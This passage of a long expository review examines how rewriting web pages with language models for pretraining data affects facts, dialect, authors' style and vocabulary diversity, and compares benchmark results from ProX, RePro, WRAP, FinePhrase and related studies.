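1. A 72-billion-parameter model rewrites the page as ordinary text.
2. Software works out the smallest set of insertions, replacements and deletions that would turn the original into the rewrite.
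3. It throws away the insertions and replacements and converts the deletions into a program.
4. A model with 0.6 billion parameters trains on about 2 million of these programs and then edits the whole corpus.

Suppose the ferry page begins with a row of menu links, and the large model removes them but also changes "wee" to "small". The program includes only the removal, so it deletes the links and keeps "wee".

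To measure how much a free rewriter adds against instructions, Bi and colleagues also prompted the 72-billion-parameter model to make only deletions, then counted the words in its output that weren't in the original. It introduced between 6 and 19 new words per 1,000 tokens, depending on the quality of the page. The rate was highest for pages that DataMan had rated 4 out of 5, which needed relatively little work. ProX introduced at most 0.32 per 1,000 tokens, and RefineX introduced none. In preliminary comparisons, GPT-4o made fewer unwanted edits than the 72-billion-parameter model, so better rewriters may reduce this problem.

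Editing programs are very good at preserving dialect and personal style, but they can still delete facts. A short line without a verb, such as "Ferry keeper 1911–1914: Ishbel Munro", looks rather like a menu entry, and a single command would remove it. RefineX cut more text than the other methods that Bi and colleagues compared, but they don't count the facts in what it cut. They do report how often each method lowered a page's DataMan rating. For pages rated 4, this happened to 4.9% with RefineX, 5.6% with ProX and 3.6% with free rewriting. But DataMan rates the new text without comparing it to the original, so a well-written page wouldn't necessarily get a lower rating for a missing name.

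ProX's option of dropping whole documents also brings back the problem of filters that discard minority writing.

### What the trained models gained

Yu and Xiong trained student models on original and rewritten text, 7.2 billion tokens of each, and tested them on 22 tasks. In the scores below, 0 means no better than guessing and 1 means perfect.

| Training text | 400 million parameters | 1.4 billion parameters |
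|---|---|---|
| Original text only | 0.190 | 0.286 |
| Original text and WRAP | 0.195 | 0.283 |
| Original text and ProX | 0.196 | 0.290 |
| Original text and ReWire | 0.201 | 0.290 |
| Original text and RePro | 0.217 | 0.299 |

Removing the faithfulness rewards lowered the smaller model's score from 0.217 to 0.195, slightly below the 0.198 for plain prompting with Qwen3-4B. Staying close to the source therefore seems to help the student model as well as limiting damage. When Yu and Xiong drew three samples of original text, the smaller model's score varied by only about 0.0003, so sampling chance is unlikely to explain a drop of 0.022. They did not repeat the rewriter's training, which might produce more variation.

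With no original text in the mix, ReWire scored 0.187 at the smaller size, just below the original text's 0.190. A 1-billion-parameter version of RePro scored 0.202. This comparison slightly favors both rewriters because they could draw on the whole pool of 72 billion tokens, while the original text came only from pages that had passed the quality filter.

At the larger size, free rephrasing by itself brought no advantage. ProX hardly adds a word, yet it did as well as ReWire, which uses a 70-billion-parameter model to write freely. RePro beat ProX by about 0.009, and a developer would have to weigh that gain against the fact that ProX preserves the original wording more reliably.

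RePro was also the only method that beat original text on the language-understanding tasks at both sizes, though by only 0.001 at the larger one. Yu and Xiong suggest that its rewrites still resemble human writing. But none of the 22 tasks focuses on obscure facts or minority dialects.

### Rare pages and the last filter

Like Jiang and colleagues' similarity scores, RePro's 95% is an average, which can stay high even if RePro fails on rare pages. At the 0.03% rate Deas and colleagues found in FineWeb, a sample of 30,000 texts would contain about nine in African American English. If RePro's rewrites supported none of the key points in those nine texts and 95% of those in the rest, the average would still round to 95%. Yu and Xiong don't report separate results for dialects, personal accounts or obscure subjects.

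After rewriting every page in the pool, RePro and ReWire also score the results with a classifier and keep roughly the top tenth. The classifier's training examples of good text were AI-written answers to instructions and popular posts on a Reddit forum for simple explanations. A rewrite that faithfully preserves an odd page may score badly because it doesn't resemble those examples.

Some examples in *RePro* show how this could work. A rewritten item about a fashion model's appearance in *Elle* magazine rose from the 16th percentile of quality to the 33rd, still far too low to keep. A programmer's interview question rose from the 5th to the 98th. In the original, someone answers "i THINK" and works out the result in a few words, while the rewrite gives a confident step-by-step explanation.

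High scores from this classifier don't guarantee that a page kept its facts, either. Yu and Xiong tried using it in place of DataMan as the quality reward, and the rewriter learned to get high scores by adopting an academic tone. That rewriter produced the version of the Gallipoli page that lost all five death tolls. Yu and Xiong rejected the classifier as a reward but still used it to choose which rewrites to train the student model on.

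Without rewriting, though, the same sort of filter would have discarded nine-tenths of the original pages. Nguyen and colleagues found that only about 18% of the pages behind their selected rewrites had also passed the filter in their original form, so adding the rewrites increased the share of the pool's pages represented from 10% to about 18%.

Developers could get a similar gain by loosening the filter to keep the best 20% of original pages, which would also preserve their wording. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests with a 1-billion-parameter model, the looser filter scored 0.282 and the mixture of original and rewritten text scored 0.299. With 3 billion parameters, the scores were 0.363 and 0.364, but giving the original text 60% of the weight raised the mixture's score to 0.375.

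## What rewriting does to an author's language

A rewrite can keep every fact and still replace the author's way of writing. Most of the evidence on this comes from research on writing assistants, which people use to polish essays and papers, rather than on training data. But the task is much the same, since a prompt such as "Please rewrite the following story" hardly differs from WRAP's request for a paraphrase.

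### Traces of a first language

People who write in a second language carry over habits from their first. Japanese, Chinese and Korean have no articles, for example, and scientists from those language groups tend to use "a" and "the" less often in English. Utami and Sasano (2026), in *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, tested how well such traces survive rewriting. (L1 is linguists' shorthand for a first language.)

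Researchers trained two classifiers, one based on Qwen3-14B and one on Gemma-3-12B, to identify an author's language background from the abstract of a scientific paper. The eight options were American English, British English, French, German, Italian, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The test abstracts came from papers on language technology, 50 for each group in each of three periods. The second period starts in 2016, when Google released its neural translation system, and the third in 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4.

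Qwen3-14B, Gemma-3-12B and GPT-4o then rewrote the abstracts, with prompts ranging from light proofreading to fully improving fluency. Neither classifier scored rewrites from its own base model. The F1 scores below combine precision and recall into one number with a maximum of 1. Random guessing would score about 0.13.

| Period | F1 on original abstracts | F1 on rewritten abstracts |
|---|---|---|
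| Up to 2015 | 0.72–0.73 | 0.37–0.57 |
| 2016–2022 | 0.61–0.64 | 0.35–0.46 |
| 2023–2025 | 0.60–0.62 | 0.34–0.41 |

Rewriting made authors' backgrounds much harder to identify in every period. The smallest drop from rewriting, 0.15, was larger than the decline between the oldest and newest original abstracts (0.11 or 0.12).

Most of that decline happened between the first and second periods, before people had tools like ChatGPT. The further decline after 2022 was too small to rule out chance. Utami and Sasano suspect that machine translation had already made scientists' English more uniform, but the topics and number of papers also changed over those years. So a developer who trains on recent original text may not get the full range of human writing habits either.

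The effect varied a lot between groups. The next table covers GPT-4o's rewrites of the oldest abstracts, as scored by the Qwen classifier. The last two columns are calculated from the published precision and recall, so the figures after rewriting are approximate.

| Group | Correctly identified before | Correctly identified after | Abstracts with this label before | Abstracts with this label after |
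|---|---|---|---|---|
| American English | 70% | 77% | 58 | 114 |
| British English | 56% | 11% | 43 | 19 |
| French | 64% | 26% | 41 | 24 |
| German | 70% | 49% | 52 | 49 |
| Italian | 82% | 46% | 59 | 39 |
| Chinese | 92% | 53% | 55 | 29 |
| Japanese | 72% | 42% | 45 | 39 |
| Korean | 76% | 77% | 47 | 86 |

After rewriting, the classifier labeled almost no abstracts British and about twice as many American as before. Utami and Sasano interpret this as a shift toward American conventions. But the number of abstracts labeled Korean also nearly doubled, which Americanization doesn't easily explain. Among the newest abstracts, the number labeled American rose only from about 85 to 97, while the number labeled Korean rose from about 106 to 168. The study is stronger evidence that rewriting reduces differences between groups than that it shifts text toward American English.

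The result may also overstate the loss. Both classifiers were trained only on original abstracts, so one trained on rewrites might detect traces of an author's language that these two missed. The language labels are also estimates that combine a model's prediction from each author's name with the country where the author works.

### Richer words in more similar stories

Rewriting should remove more of the author's language from personal stories than from scientific abstracts, which are already formal. *Voice Under Revision* (Van Nuenen, 2026) took 300 personal stories from sources including Reddit posts and transcripts of spoken memories, and had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each rewrite every story.

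When the prompt was to improve the story while preserving its meaning, contractions such as "can't" fell by 31% and first-person pronouns by 9%. Commas rose by 67%, and the share of stories containing a dash rose from 26% to 72%. "Because" and similar words became less common, while phrases like "looking back" became more common. Each of the study's 13 main measures moved in the same direction for all three models.

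One of those measures seems to contradict the idea that rewriting makes language less diverse. Vocabulary diversity rose by 53% on a standard measure, MTLD (measure of textual lexical diversity). To calculate it, software reads through a text and tracks the ratio of different words to total words so far. This ratio starts at 1 and falls as words repeat. When it drops to a threshold, usually 0.72, the software ends the segment and starts counting again. MTLD is the average segment length in words, so a text scores higher if it goes longer without much repetition.

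A rewriter raises this score partly by replacing repeated words with synonyms. Someone telling a story may say "the boat" four times in a row, where a model would write "the boat", "the ferry", "the vessel" and "the craft". The rewrites also contained fewer function words, such as "the" and "of", which repeat more than any other words.

But MTLD measures diversity within a text, so it can't show whether every story now has the same vessel and the same craft in it. Van Nuenen found that diversity between texts fell. Across 58 measures of style, Claude's rewrites were on average 9% closer to their common center than the originals were to theirs. GPT-2, an older language model, also predicted all three models' rewrites more easily than the originals, even though the rewrites had a more varied vocabulary.

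Rewriting can make each author's vocabulary more varied while making different authors' vocabularies more alike. In a made-up example, three people describe the Strathmorrow ferry, each using four favorite descriptive words three times. A rewriter gives all three descriptions the same set of eight descriptive words.

| | First author | Second author | Third author | Different words in the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
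| Original text | wee, cauld, dreich, auld | titchy, parky, murky, knackered | small, cold, dull, old | 12 |
| Rewritten text | compact, brisk, bleak, weathered, modest, sturdy, remote, quaint | The same eight | The same eight | 8 |

Each text now has eight different descriptive words instead of four, so scoring the texts one at a time would show an improvement in variety. But every text uses the same eight words, so the set as a whole has eight instead of twelve, and none of the authors' own descriptive words remain.

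Real authors share much more of their vocabulary than these three, and real rewrites differ because their subjects differ, so the 9% figure is much milder than the example. Van Nuenen also tried to match each rewrite to its source by style alone, using patterns of letters and average word length. This worked for 14.3% of GPT-5.4's rewrites, 1.7% of Claude's and 1.0% of Gemini's, compared with 0.3% for random guessing. A reader could easily match them by content, since the meaning stayed close to the original.

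Asking the models to preserve the author's voice made the changes in style 32% smaller on average. The models kept most contractions, but MTLD, a measure of vocabulary diversity, still rose by 35%, and first-person pronouns declined almost as much as before. Changing the temperature barely affected which features changed or by how much.

Rewritten texts can converge because casual text becomes more formal and formal text more casual. Contractions became rarer in transcripts of speech but slightly more common in formal written recollections. A corpus's average contraction rate could therefore stay the same even if its most casual and most formal pages both disappeared.

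### Vocabulary across a whole collection

An older study found a similar pattern in vocabulary. In *Quantifying the Risks of Tool-assisted Rephrasing to Linguistic Diversity*, Wang and Spitz (2024) ran 819 human texts of eight kinds, including novels, speeches and instruction manuals, through eight rephrasing tools. GPT-4 enlarged the vocabulary within each kind of text much more than that of the whole collection. ChatGPT enlarged it within each kind but shrank it overall. These results are consistent with a model adding the same words to novels as to manuals.

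A developer could detect this by counting how quickly new words appear as a corpus grows. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) compared human and model-written text for fine-tuning and found that vocabulary grew much faster in the human text than in text from any of the models. The two kinds of text scored almost the same on diversity of meaning (0.97 for human text and 0.95 for model text). Such a score, like the average pairwise similarity of the 4chan posts, can look normal while rare words disappear.

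Korean journal abstracts are a second example of texts that each use a wider vocabulary but share more words with one another. In *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts*, Lee (2026) examined 398,296 abstracts published since 2018. The average abstract contained about 87 different word units (roughly, dictionary forms) before 2023 and about 98 in 2026. Certain words also spread across abstracts. The verb *sisahada* ("suggest") appeared in 21.4% of abstracts in 2026, compared with 5.3% expected from earlier trends. At least one of a set of 47 such words appeared in 60%, compared with an expected 27%. Plainer expressions declined, and *araboda* ("look into") fell to about a quarter of its expected level.

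Published abstracts can't show how much of this came from rewriting, because authors may have drafted with a model or simply picked up its vocabulary. Lee therefore also had several models rewrite or lightly polish real abstracts from 2019. *Araboda* appeared in 9% of the originals and in none of the full rewrites. Light polishing added few of the 47 fashionable words, but it still reduced *araboda* to between 0% and 3%. These tests used at most 100 abstracts per model, so each percentage reflects only a few texts. The results still suggest that asking for light polishing is more effective at limiting new vocabulary than at preserving the author's plain words.

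### How people revise the same essays

Any revision changes words, so some of these effects might come from revision itself. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compares human and model revisions of the same drafts. It uses 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had revised the essay after receiving an expert's comments. The researchers gave the first drafts and comments to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku.

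To compare the drafts, the researchers counted how often each word appeared and calculated the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two sets of frequencies. The divergence is 0 if both drafts use the same words equally often and, on the usual scale, 1 if they share no words. The students' own revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3. Claude Haiku, which changed meaning the least of the three models, averaged 0.48. GPT-5-mini's average was nearly three times the students', and many of its revisions scored above 0.7.

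The models did this even when the prompt allowed only minimal, necessary corrections. They removed 31% to 56% of the pronouns and used 40% to 87% more adjectives, while the students rarely changed the share of any word class by more than 5%.

Some edits changed the meaning. One student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that "perhaps" America wasn't ready for self-driving cars. When Claude Haiku was prompted to fix only the grammar, it reversed the comparison, writing that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits, and dropped "perhaps".

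Abdulhai and colleagues plotted the essays by meaning and found that the students' revisions moved in many directions, while nearly all the models' revisions moved in the same one. The models' revisions ended up in an area of the plot that contained no human essay. Because the essays covered only one topic, it is hard to tell whether the models shift essays toward a particular style or a particular opinion about self-driving cars. The comparison is also slightly biased against the models' revisions, because the students were revising their own work, and a human editor might have changed a stranger's essay more.

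### Rare kinds of sentence

Uncommon sentence structures can disappear as well as uncommon words. In *Domain Regeneration*, Ju, Blix and Williams (2025) had models reproduce three large collections of text and compared the grammar with that of the originals. They gave the model the first 256 words of each of 6.4 million Wikipedia articles and had it write the rest. They did the same with the first 180 words of news articles, but gave it only the titles of posts from a forum of simple explanations.

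They then measured several properties of every sentence, such as how deeply its phrases nest inside one another. On nearly every measure, the models' sentences varied less than the human ones. Where the human text had a long tail of unusually complex sentences, the models' version usually had a shorter one. The tail includes correct but rare sentences such as "That the ferry had closed surprised nobody", whose subject is a whole clause.

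The models reduced variety within each of the three collections but kept the collections distinct, and even exaggerated some differences between them. For the most part, they made the Wikipedia text more complex than the original and kept the simple explanations at least as simple as before. A check that only compared the average encyclopedia article with the average forum answer would miss this loss of variety.

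This experiment probably overstates what a rewriter would do, since a rewriter has the original sentences to work from. Ju and colleagues used a temperature of 1.0, which leaves a model's probabilities unchanged, so low temperature can't explain the narrowing. They also noticed that spellings in "-ise" often became "-ize", which resembles the near-disappearance of British English from the scientific abstracts.

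### Preference training and sampling

An early experiment suggested that the loss of variety comes partly from training models on people's preferences. In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2023) hired 38 writers to produce 300 short opinion essays. The writers wrote 100 alone, 100 with suggestions from GPT-3 and 100 with suggestions from InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained further on human feedback. Each model supplied about a third of the text in the essays it was used for.

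| | Alone | With GPT-3 | With InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average similarity of essays on the same topic (0 to 1) | 0.154 | 0.158 | 0.166 |
| Share of key points that were distinct | 94% | 93% | 88% |

Only InstructGPT made the essays significantly more alike. The sentences people wrote themselves stayed as varied as before, so the similarity came from the model's text. Writers who accept suggestions still control most of the essay, whereas a rewriting model produces all of the text, so the effect on a rewritten corpus could be larger.

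The pattern may have continued in newer systems. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) finds that newer instruction-tuned models use a narrower range of words and grammatical constructions than earlier ones, while the variety in human news writing has stayed stable.

Awad and colleagues measured how many words sampling settings rule out. They chose 100 moderately uncommon words, such as "crimson", "petitions" and "nodding", and found each in ten passages from books published before 1919. For each passage, they gave a model the text before the word and checked whether the sampling settings would allow that word next.

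At developers' recommended or default settings, between 22% and 57% of the words, depending on the model, could not be generated in any of the ten passages. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, at temperature 0.7 and top-p 0.9, the figure was 31%. Nemotron-CC used the same top-p with a lower temperature, which is stricter.

Preference training made little difference on average in this test. Across all settings, 74.0% of the words were possible in at least one passage for models without it and 72.8% for models with it. But the effect varied widely between models. Training to follow instructions raised the share of impossible words from 22% to 57% in one small Gemma 4 model and lowered it in a Gemma 3 model.

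Awad and colleagues tested only continuation, so these figures don't mean that rewriters lose a third of uncommon words. A rewriter would usually have "crimson" in the source text to copy. Even in continuation, many words could fit at any one point in a story, so a model that can't write "crimson" there might still write it elsewhere. The same test on rewriting would be more informative and simple to run, since it only requires putting the original passage in the prompt.

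### Models trained on altered language

Nearly all of these studies measure only the texts and don't train a student model on them, so they can't show whether a narrower corpus narrows what a model can write or understand. The closest experiments that do train one involve languages with little available text, where developers often translate English to get more.

Velasco and Roque (2025), in *Scaling, Simplification, and Adaptation*, used Llama 3.1 8B to rewrite about 4 billion tokens of English in simpler words and shorter sentences. The total word count fell by 7%, but the number of different words fell by 25%, from 12.7 million to 9.6 million. Many of these must be misspellings and codes, since English doesn't have 12 million words. The researchers translated both versions into Indonesian and Tamil and trained small models on the results.

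Models trained on the simplified version were worse at predicting text by native writers in both languages. In Tamil, this was true even though the simplified version had more tokens (5.2 billion compared with 4.8 billion). So a loss of variety in the training text can carry over to the student model. The simplification was deliberate, and an ordinary rewriter would probably remove less variety.

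Further training on native text repaired some of the damage. The Tamil results below come from a grammar test on which guessing scores 50%.

| Model size | Translation of original English | Translation of simplified English | Original English, then native text | Simplified English, then native text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million parameters | 66.2% | 61.3% | 69.1% | 72.1% |
| 355 million parameters | 65.5% | 65.1% | 72.8% | 76.0% |
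| 774 million parameters | 62.8% | 62.8% | 72.8% | 70.9% |

Two of the three models that began with simplified text ended up better at grammar. But Velasco and Roque conclude that tasks involving cultural nuance, such as recognizing toxic language, need more native text.

Some tests can miss this kind of loss. In *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), models trained on native Norwegian text did better than models trained on translations on questions about Norwegian idioms and local knowledge, but the models trained on translations sometimes did better on Norwegian versions of standard English-language tests. A developer who ran only the standard tests could conclude that the translations were just as good. Translation also changes what a corpus is about, so the idiom results don't isolate the effect of wording.

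*The Dialect Tax* (2026) offers indirect evidence that replacing one form of English with another affects a student model. It compares the adjustments that different texts produce in a model during training. These adjustments differed more between a dialect passage and its standard English equivalent than between two standard English passages on unrelated topics. The result could support arguments for or against rewriting, because standardizing a dialect page greatly changes what the model learns from it but may also make it easier to learn from.

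A model can also write training data in dialect if prompted to. In *DialectLLM* (2026), fine-tuning on model-written dialogues in several dialects raised models' accuracy on dialect tasks from about 30% to 90%. The test dialogues came from the same generator, so the models may not do as well with real speakers.

None of these experiments trains one student model on dialect pages and another on standard English rewrites of the same pages. That comparison would show most directly what a model loses when "wisnae" becomes "was not". Some developers already rewrite their training data without that evidence. In the *BYOL* (2026) pipeline for languages with very little text, a large multilingual model rephrases all the real text before training, so the student model never sees the original wording. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026), which describes a 2.8-trillion-token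 corpus for 22 Indian languages, warns that fluent text can still be unsuitable for training if it loses information or departs too far from how people naturally write.

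## Benchmark comparisons of rewritten web text

Developers of rewriting methods usually train student models on rewritten web pages and test the models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions. The scores usually rise, and this is the strongest argument that rewriting does no harm, but the developers seldom check what the pages lost.

### Faster training and higher scores

Later comparisons followed the pattern of the 2024 WRAP study, in which Maini and colleagues estimated that mixing rewritten and original text made pretraining about three times faster. Their 1.3-billion-parameter model averaged 49.4% on eight general tests after training on 85 billion tokens of original text and a similar amount of rewrites. A model trained on 170 billion tokens of original text alone averaged 47.3%.

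*BeyondWeb* (2025), from the data-curation company DatologyAI, reports a bigger gain. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on lightly filtered web text averaged 56.6% on 14 benchmarks. When rewritten text made up 40% of the training data, the average rose to 63.7%, and the model needed 23 billion tokens instead of 180 billion to match the original score. Part of the gain comes from better source pages, because DatologyAI rewrote a selected subset of a different corpus. A smaller experiment removes this advantage. A 1-billion-parameter model averaged 45.5% after two passes over the same 10 billion tokens of good web text, and 49.2% after one pass over that text and one over a rewrite of it.

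Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models for *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* and judged them by loss, which measures how badly a model predicts each token of text outside its training data. At the larger data budgets, models trained on one-third rewritten and two-thirds original text reached a given loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on original text alone. Training only on rewrites was no faster than training only on original text.

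Kang and colleagues used unfiltered web text as their baseline, which is easy to improve on. *Rephrasing natural text data with different languages and quality levels* repeats the WRAP experiment, extends it to web text in English, German, Italian and Spanish, and finds that the gains from rewriting shrink as source quality rises.

### The Hugging Face experiments

Niklaus and colleagues made the most thorough comparison, generating over a trillion tokens to find out which prompts, rewriting models and source pages work best.

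In the standard setup, a small model, Gemma 3 1B, rewrote about 10.5 billion tokens of FineWeb-HQ, a set of web pages that a classifier had rated highly educational. A new 1.2-billion-parameter student model was then trained on 21 billion tokens, half rewritten and half original, and tested on 12 benchmarks covering general knowledge, reading, reasoning, everyday language understanding, math and tables.

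The comparison used prompts from Nemotron-CC, ReWire and *BeyondWeb*, along with four new ones. The new prompts turn a page into a math word problem, a list of frequently asked questions (FAQ), a table with one question and answer about it, or a step-by-step tutorial.

| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| Tables written by SmolLM2 1.7B, plus original text | 17.18 |
| Math problems written by Gemma 3 1B, plus original text | 15.31 |
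| Nemotron-CC's question-answer pairs written by Gemma 3 1B, plus original text | 14.58 |
| DCLM, the best original corpus tested | 13.77 |
| FineWeb-HQ, original text only | 11.82 |

These scores are not plain percentages of correct answers. Every model scores below 10 on HellaSwag, one of the tests, even though guessing among its four options would get 25% of the questions right.

The top result led to FinePhrase, a public dataset of 486 billion tokens that SmolLM2 1.7B wrote in the four new formats. To check whether luck could explain the gains, Niklaus and colleagues repeated the training with different random seeds, which determine a model's starting weights and the order of its data. At four student sizes between 0.5 and 6.2 billion parameters, replacing half the original text with tables raised the average score by 4.7 to 5.2 points. The standard deviation between seeds was only 0.16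 to 0.49 points.

These scores should have fallen if rewriting removed much of what a student model needs. Scores on TriviaQA, the set of general-knowledge questions, also rose, from 11.62 with the original pages to 15.45 when Gemma's tables replaced half of them. Leaked test questions don't seem to explain the gains, because the rewrites overlapped with the benchmarks slightly less often than the source pages did. DatologyAI's *Eating the Rainbow*, an introduction for non-researchers, concludes that with rewriting "the facts and the real-world distribution survive".

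Rewriting does not always raise benchmark scores. When Niklaus and colleagues turned DCLM pages into tutorials and mixed them with original DCLM text, the average benchmark score was 13.69, slightly below the 13.77 for DCLM alone. This fits the finding that rewriting helps less when the source text is already good.

### Reading tests and everyday scenes

Much of the improvement comes from reading comprehension. Tables written by SmolLM2 raised the score on SQuAD, which tests this skill, by 18.72 points over DCLM. SQuAD counts for a twelfth of the average, so this gain adds about 1.6 points, nearly half of the best table mixture's 3.41-point lead.

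SQuAD supplies a passage with each question, so a student model can do well without remembering any facts. The table prompt also gives the model practice at a very similar task, because every rewrite should end with a question and answer about the table above it. Niklaus and colleagues warn against confusing generally better training text with "benchmark-format alignment", where the training text happens to look like the test.

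On HellaSwag, which requires choosing the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, the same tables scored 7.66. FineWeb-HQ scored 7.51 by itself, so adding tables to it didn't lower the score. DCLM scored 9.25, but the tables didn't come from DCLM, so that gap doesn't show a loss from rewriting.

The damage appears when a student model trains on rewrites alone. The figures below are for Gemma 3 1B's rewrites of FineWeb-HQ.

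| Format | Average, rewrites alone | Average, with original text | HellaSwag, rewrites alone | HellaSwag, with original text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 15.20 | 15.31 | 6.99 | 7.68 |
| FAQ | 13.12 | 14.45 | 6.63 | 7.70 |
| Table | 13.74 | 14.83 | 6.05 | 7.38 |
| Tutorial | 12.32 | 14.30 | 6.39 | 7.71 |

Without any original text, all four formats beat the source pages' average of 11.82, and all four fell below the source pages' 7.51 on HellaSwag. A developer who looked only at the average would have concluded that every format was an improvement. (Some of the difference between the columns could come from repetition, if the student model had to train on the same rewrites more than once to reach 21 billion tokens.)

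HellaSwag uses ordinary scenes, so it doesn't test rare content. Performance on it probably depends on informal prose about daily life, which rewriting replaces with tables and tutorials. Filtering for educational pages seems to remove this prose too. Models trained on the FineWeb pages that the educational classifier rated lowest scored 8.95 on HellaSwag, well above those trained on the highest-rated pages, but did very poorly on science questions.

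Rewriting can also raise the HellaSwag score. *BeyondWeb*, which measures accuracy and uses larger models, reports an increase from 65.7% to 69.1%. In the same comparison, WRAP's question-answer format lowered the score from 65.7% to 64.3%, even though 60% of the training text was original.

Maini and colleagues had already found a loss that average test scores didn't reveal. Their model averaged 48.2% on general tests when trained only on question-answer rewrites, and 48.4% when trained on the original text as well. But without the original text, perplexity was significantly worse on many of the 21 kinds of text they tested, including philosophy papers and old books from Project Gutenberg. They suggest that the rewrites were too clean and lacked the special characters, markup and styles of real documents.

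### High scores from incomplete rewrites

The rewrite formats that score best on benchmarks don't necessarily keep the most information from the source page. Niklaus and colleagues print four rewrites of a page about Paul Revere Williams, who in 1923 became the first black member of the American Institute of Architects. The FAQ version mentions his birth in 1894, his curved staircases, and the houses he designed in white neighborhoods that were closed to people of color. The table version lists seven celebrity clients and includes a question about them, but nothing in it reveals that Williams was black or when he lived.

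Training on all four formats would recover most of the missing details about Williams, but the study's highest average score, 17.18, came from using tables as the only rewritten format.

Rewrites into math problems can keep even less of the original page. In a typical example from Qwen3 1.7B, the task is to calculate how many revolutions a disc makes in five minutes at 120 revolutions per minute. Readers can't tell from this problem what the original page was about. If the page had listed the keepers of the Strathmorrow ferry, the rewrite would have lost all of them, even though it would still be good practice for a math test.

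Even the TriviaQA scores may be a poor measure of how much factual knowledge student models gain from their training data. Models trained only on Gemma's math problems scored 14.26, compared with 11.62 for those trained on the original pages. Math problems contain little of the knowledge TriviaQA tests, so practice at giving short answers probably explains much of the increase.

Summaries are a clearer case because they leave things out on purpose. In one of the smaller *BeyondWeb* experiments, replacing a second pass over the original text with summaries of it raised the average benchmark score from 45.5% to 46.7%. Niklaus and colleagues also got a higher average from summaries mixed with original text (13.01) than from the original text alone (11.82). In both experiments, the original half of the data would have limited any loss of facts, but the results show that benchmark averages can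 rise when the rewritten half leaves out content.

The averages don't reliably fall when rewrites contain mistakes either. When SmolLM2 wrote math problems, 57.3% of its equations were correct, compared with 78.9% for Qwen3, but SmolLM2's rewrites produced better student models. Kang and colleagues print a question-answer rewrite of an advertisement for a Porsche intercooler, which "offers 100% more cooling area than the stock unit". One question in the rewrite is what the cooling area of the stock unit is, and the answer given is 100% more than the stock unit. In the advertisement's phrase "bolts in stock location", "bolts" is a verb, but the rewrite contains a question about where the bolts go.

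A rewriter can also raise a score by changing what a page claims. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions, the WRAP model trained only on rewrites scored 44.0%, compared with 33.5% for the model trained on 170 billion tokens of original text. Maini and colleagues suggest that the rewriter corrected misconceptions. This helps when the page is wrong, but the rewriter relies only on its training, so it could also "correct" true claims that were rare or absent in its training data.

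### Thousands of identical openings

Niklaus and colleagues looked for repetition by comparing the first ten characters of 10,000 math rewrites from each of six small rewriters. The scores below are averages over all four new formats, not just math.

| Rewriter | Distinct openings | Rewrites with the most common opening | Student model's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | 1,897 | 3,235 | 16.55 |
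| Falcon 3 | 476 | 3,733 | 15.54 |
| Granite 3.1 | 1,627 | 1,152 | 14.87 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1,041 | 2,481 | 14.79 |
| Gemma 3 | 1,857 | 3,559 | 14.72 |
| Qwen3 | 40 | 7,619 | 14.49 |

Qwen3 began 7,619 of its 10,000 rewrites with the label "Problem:". Niklaus and colleagues call this template collapse and argue that a student model has less to learn from such uniform text. SmolLM2's rewrites varied much more, and the student models trained on them performed best.

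A shared opening label is weak evidence of lost content, since a prompt for math problems naturally produces texts that start with "Problem:". A smaller check of 1,000 rewrites is more worrying, because 115 from Qwen3 opened with the same introductory text, while SmolLM2's most common opening appeared only three times.

Varied openings are also only loosely linked to better student models. Falcon 3 came second with only 476 distinct openings, while Gemma 3 had almost as many as SmolLM2 and came fifth. The rank correlation across the six rewriters is about 0.49, which could easily be chance with so few rewriters.

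SmolLM2 may have done well for other reasons. Its developers had trained it on rewriting tasks, which Niklaus and colleagues think helped. It also often didn't follow the prompt. About 23% of its "math problems" contained no digits, and its math version of the Williams page is a short biography with a question on top, which kept his place in the history of his profession and the number of buildings he designed. A student model trained on these rewrites therefore got much ordinary prose along with the arithmetic.

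Instruction tuning may be one source of the repetition. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) measures how much variety of meaning a model loses in training after pretraining. In one version of the model, imitating example answers removed between 45% and 80% of the variety, depending on the task. The largest loss was on a news summarization test, where the model works from a source document, as a rewriter does. Another version, trained by reinforcement learning without the imitation step, kept between 71% and 105%. So the repetition may come partly from how developers train rewriters rather than from rewriting itself.

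### The Vendi score

Niklaus and colleagues also used the Vendi score, a measure of diversity that Dan Friedman and Adji Bousso Dieng introduced in 2023. It estimates how many effectively different items a collection contains. For a hundred texts, the score ranges from 1 if they are all identical to 100 if they have nothing in common.

To calculate it for *n* texts, software first fills an *n*-by-*n* table with the similarity of every pair, from 0 for unrelated texts to 1 for identical ones. It divides the table by *n* and finds its eigenvalues, a set of numbers that add up to 1 and describe how the similarities are concentrated. If the eigenvalues are λ<sub>1</sub>, λ<sub>2</sub> and so on, the Vendi score is

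exp(−Σ λ<sub>i</sub> ln λ<sub>i</sub>).

When a collection consists of groups of identical texts, and texts in different groups have nothing in common, each nonzero eigenvalue equals one group's share of the collection. Two groups of equal size have eigenvalues of 0.5 and 0.5, which gives a score of 2.

Niklaus and colleagues report a correlation of −0.29 (p < 0.01) between rigid, consistent formatting and the student model's performance. They say the Vendi scores confirm this relationship but don't publish the scores. The reported correlation doesn't involve the Vendi score, and it doesn't measure whether rare facts survived. It is also modest, since squaring it gives 0.08, which means differences in formatting would account for about 8% of the variation in performance.

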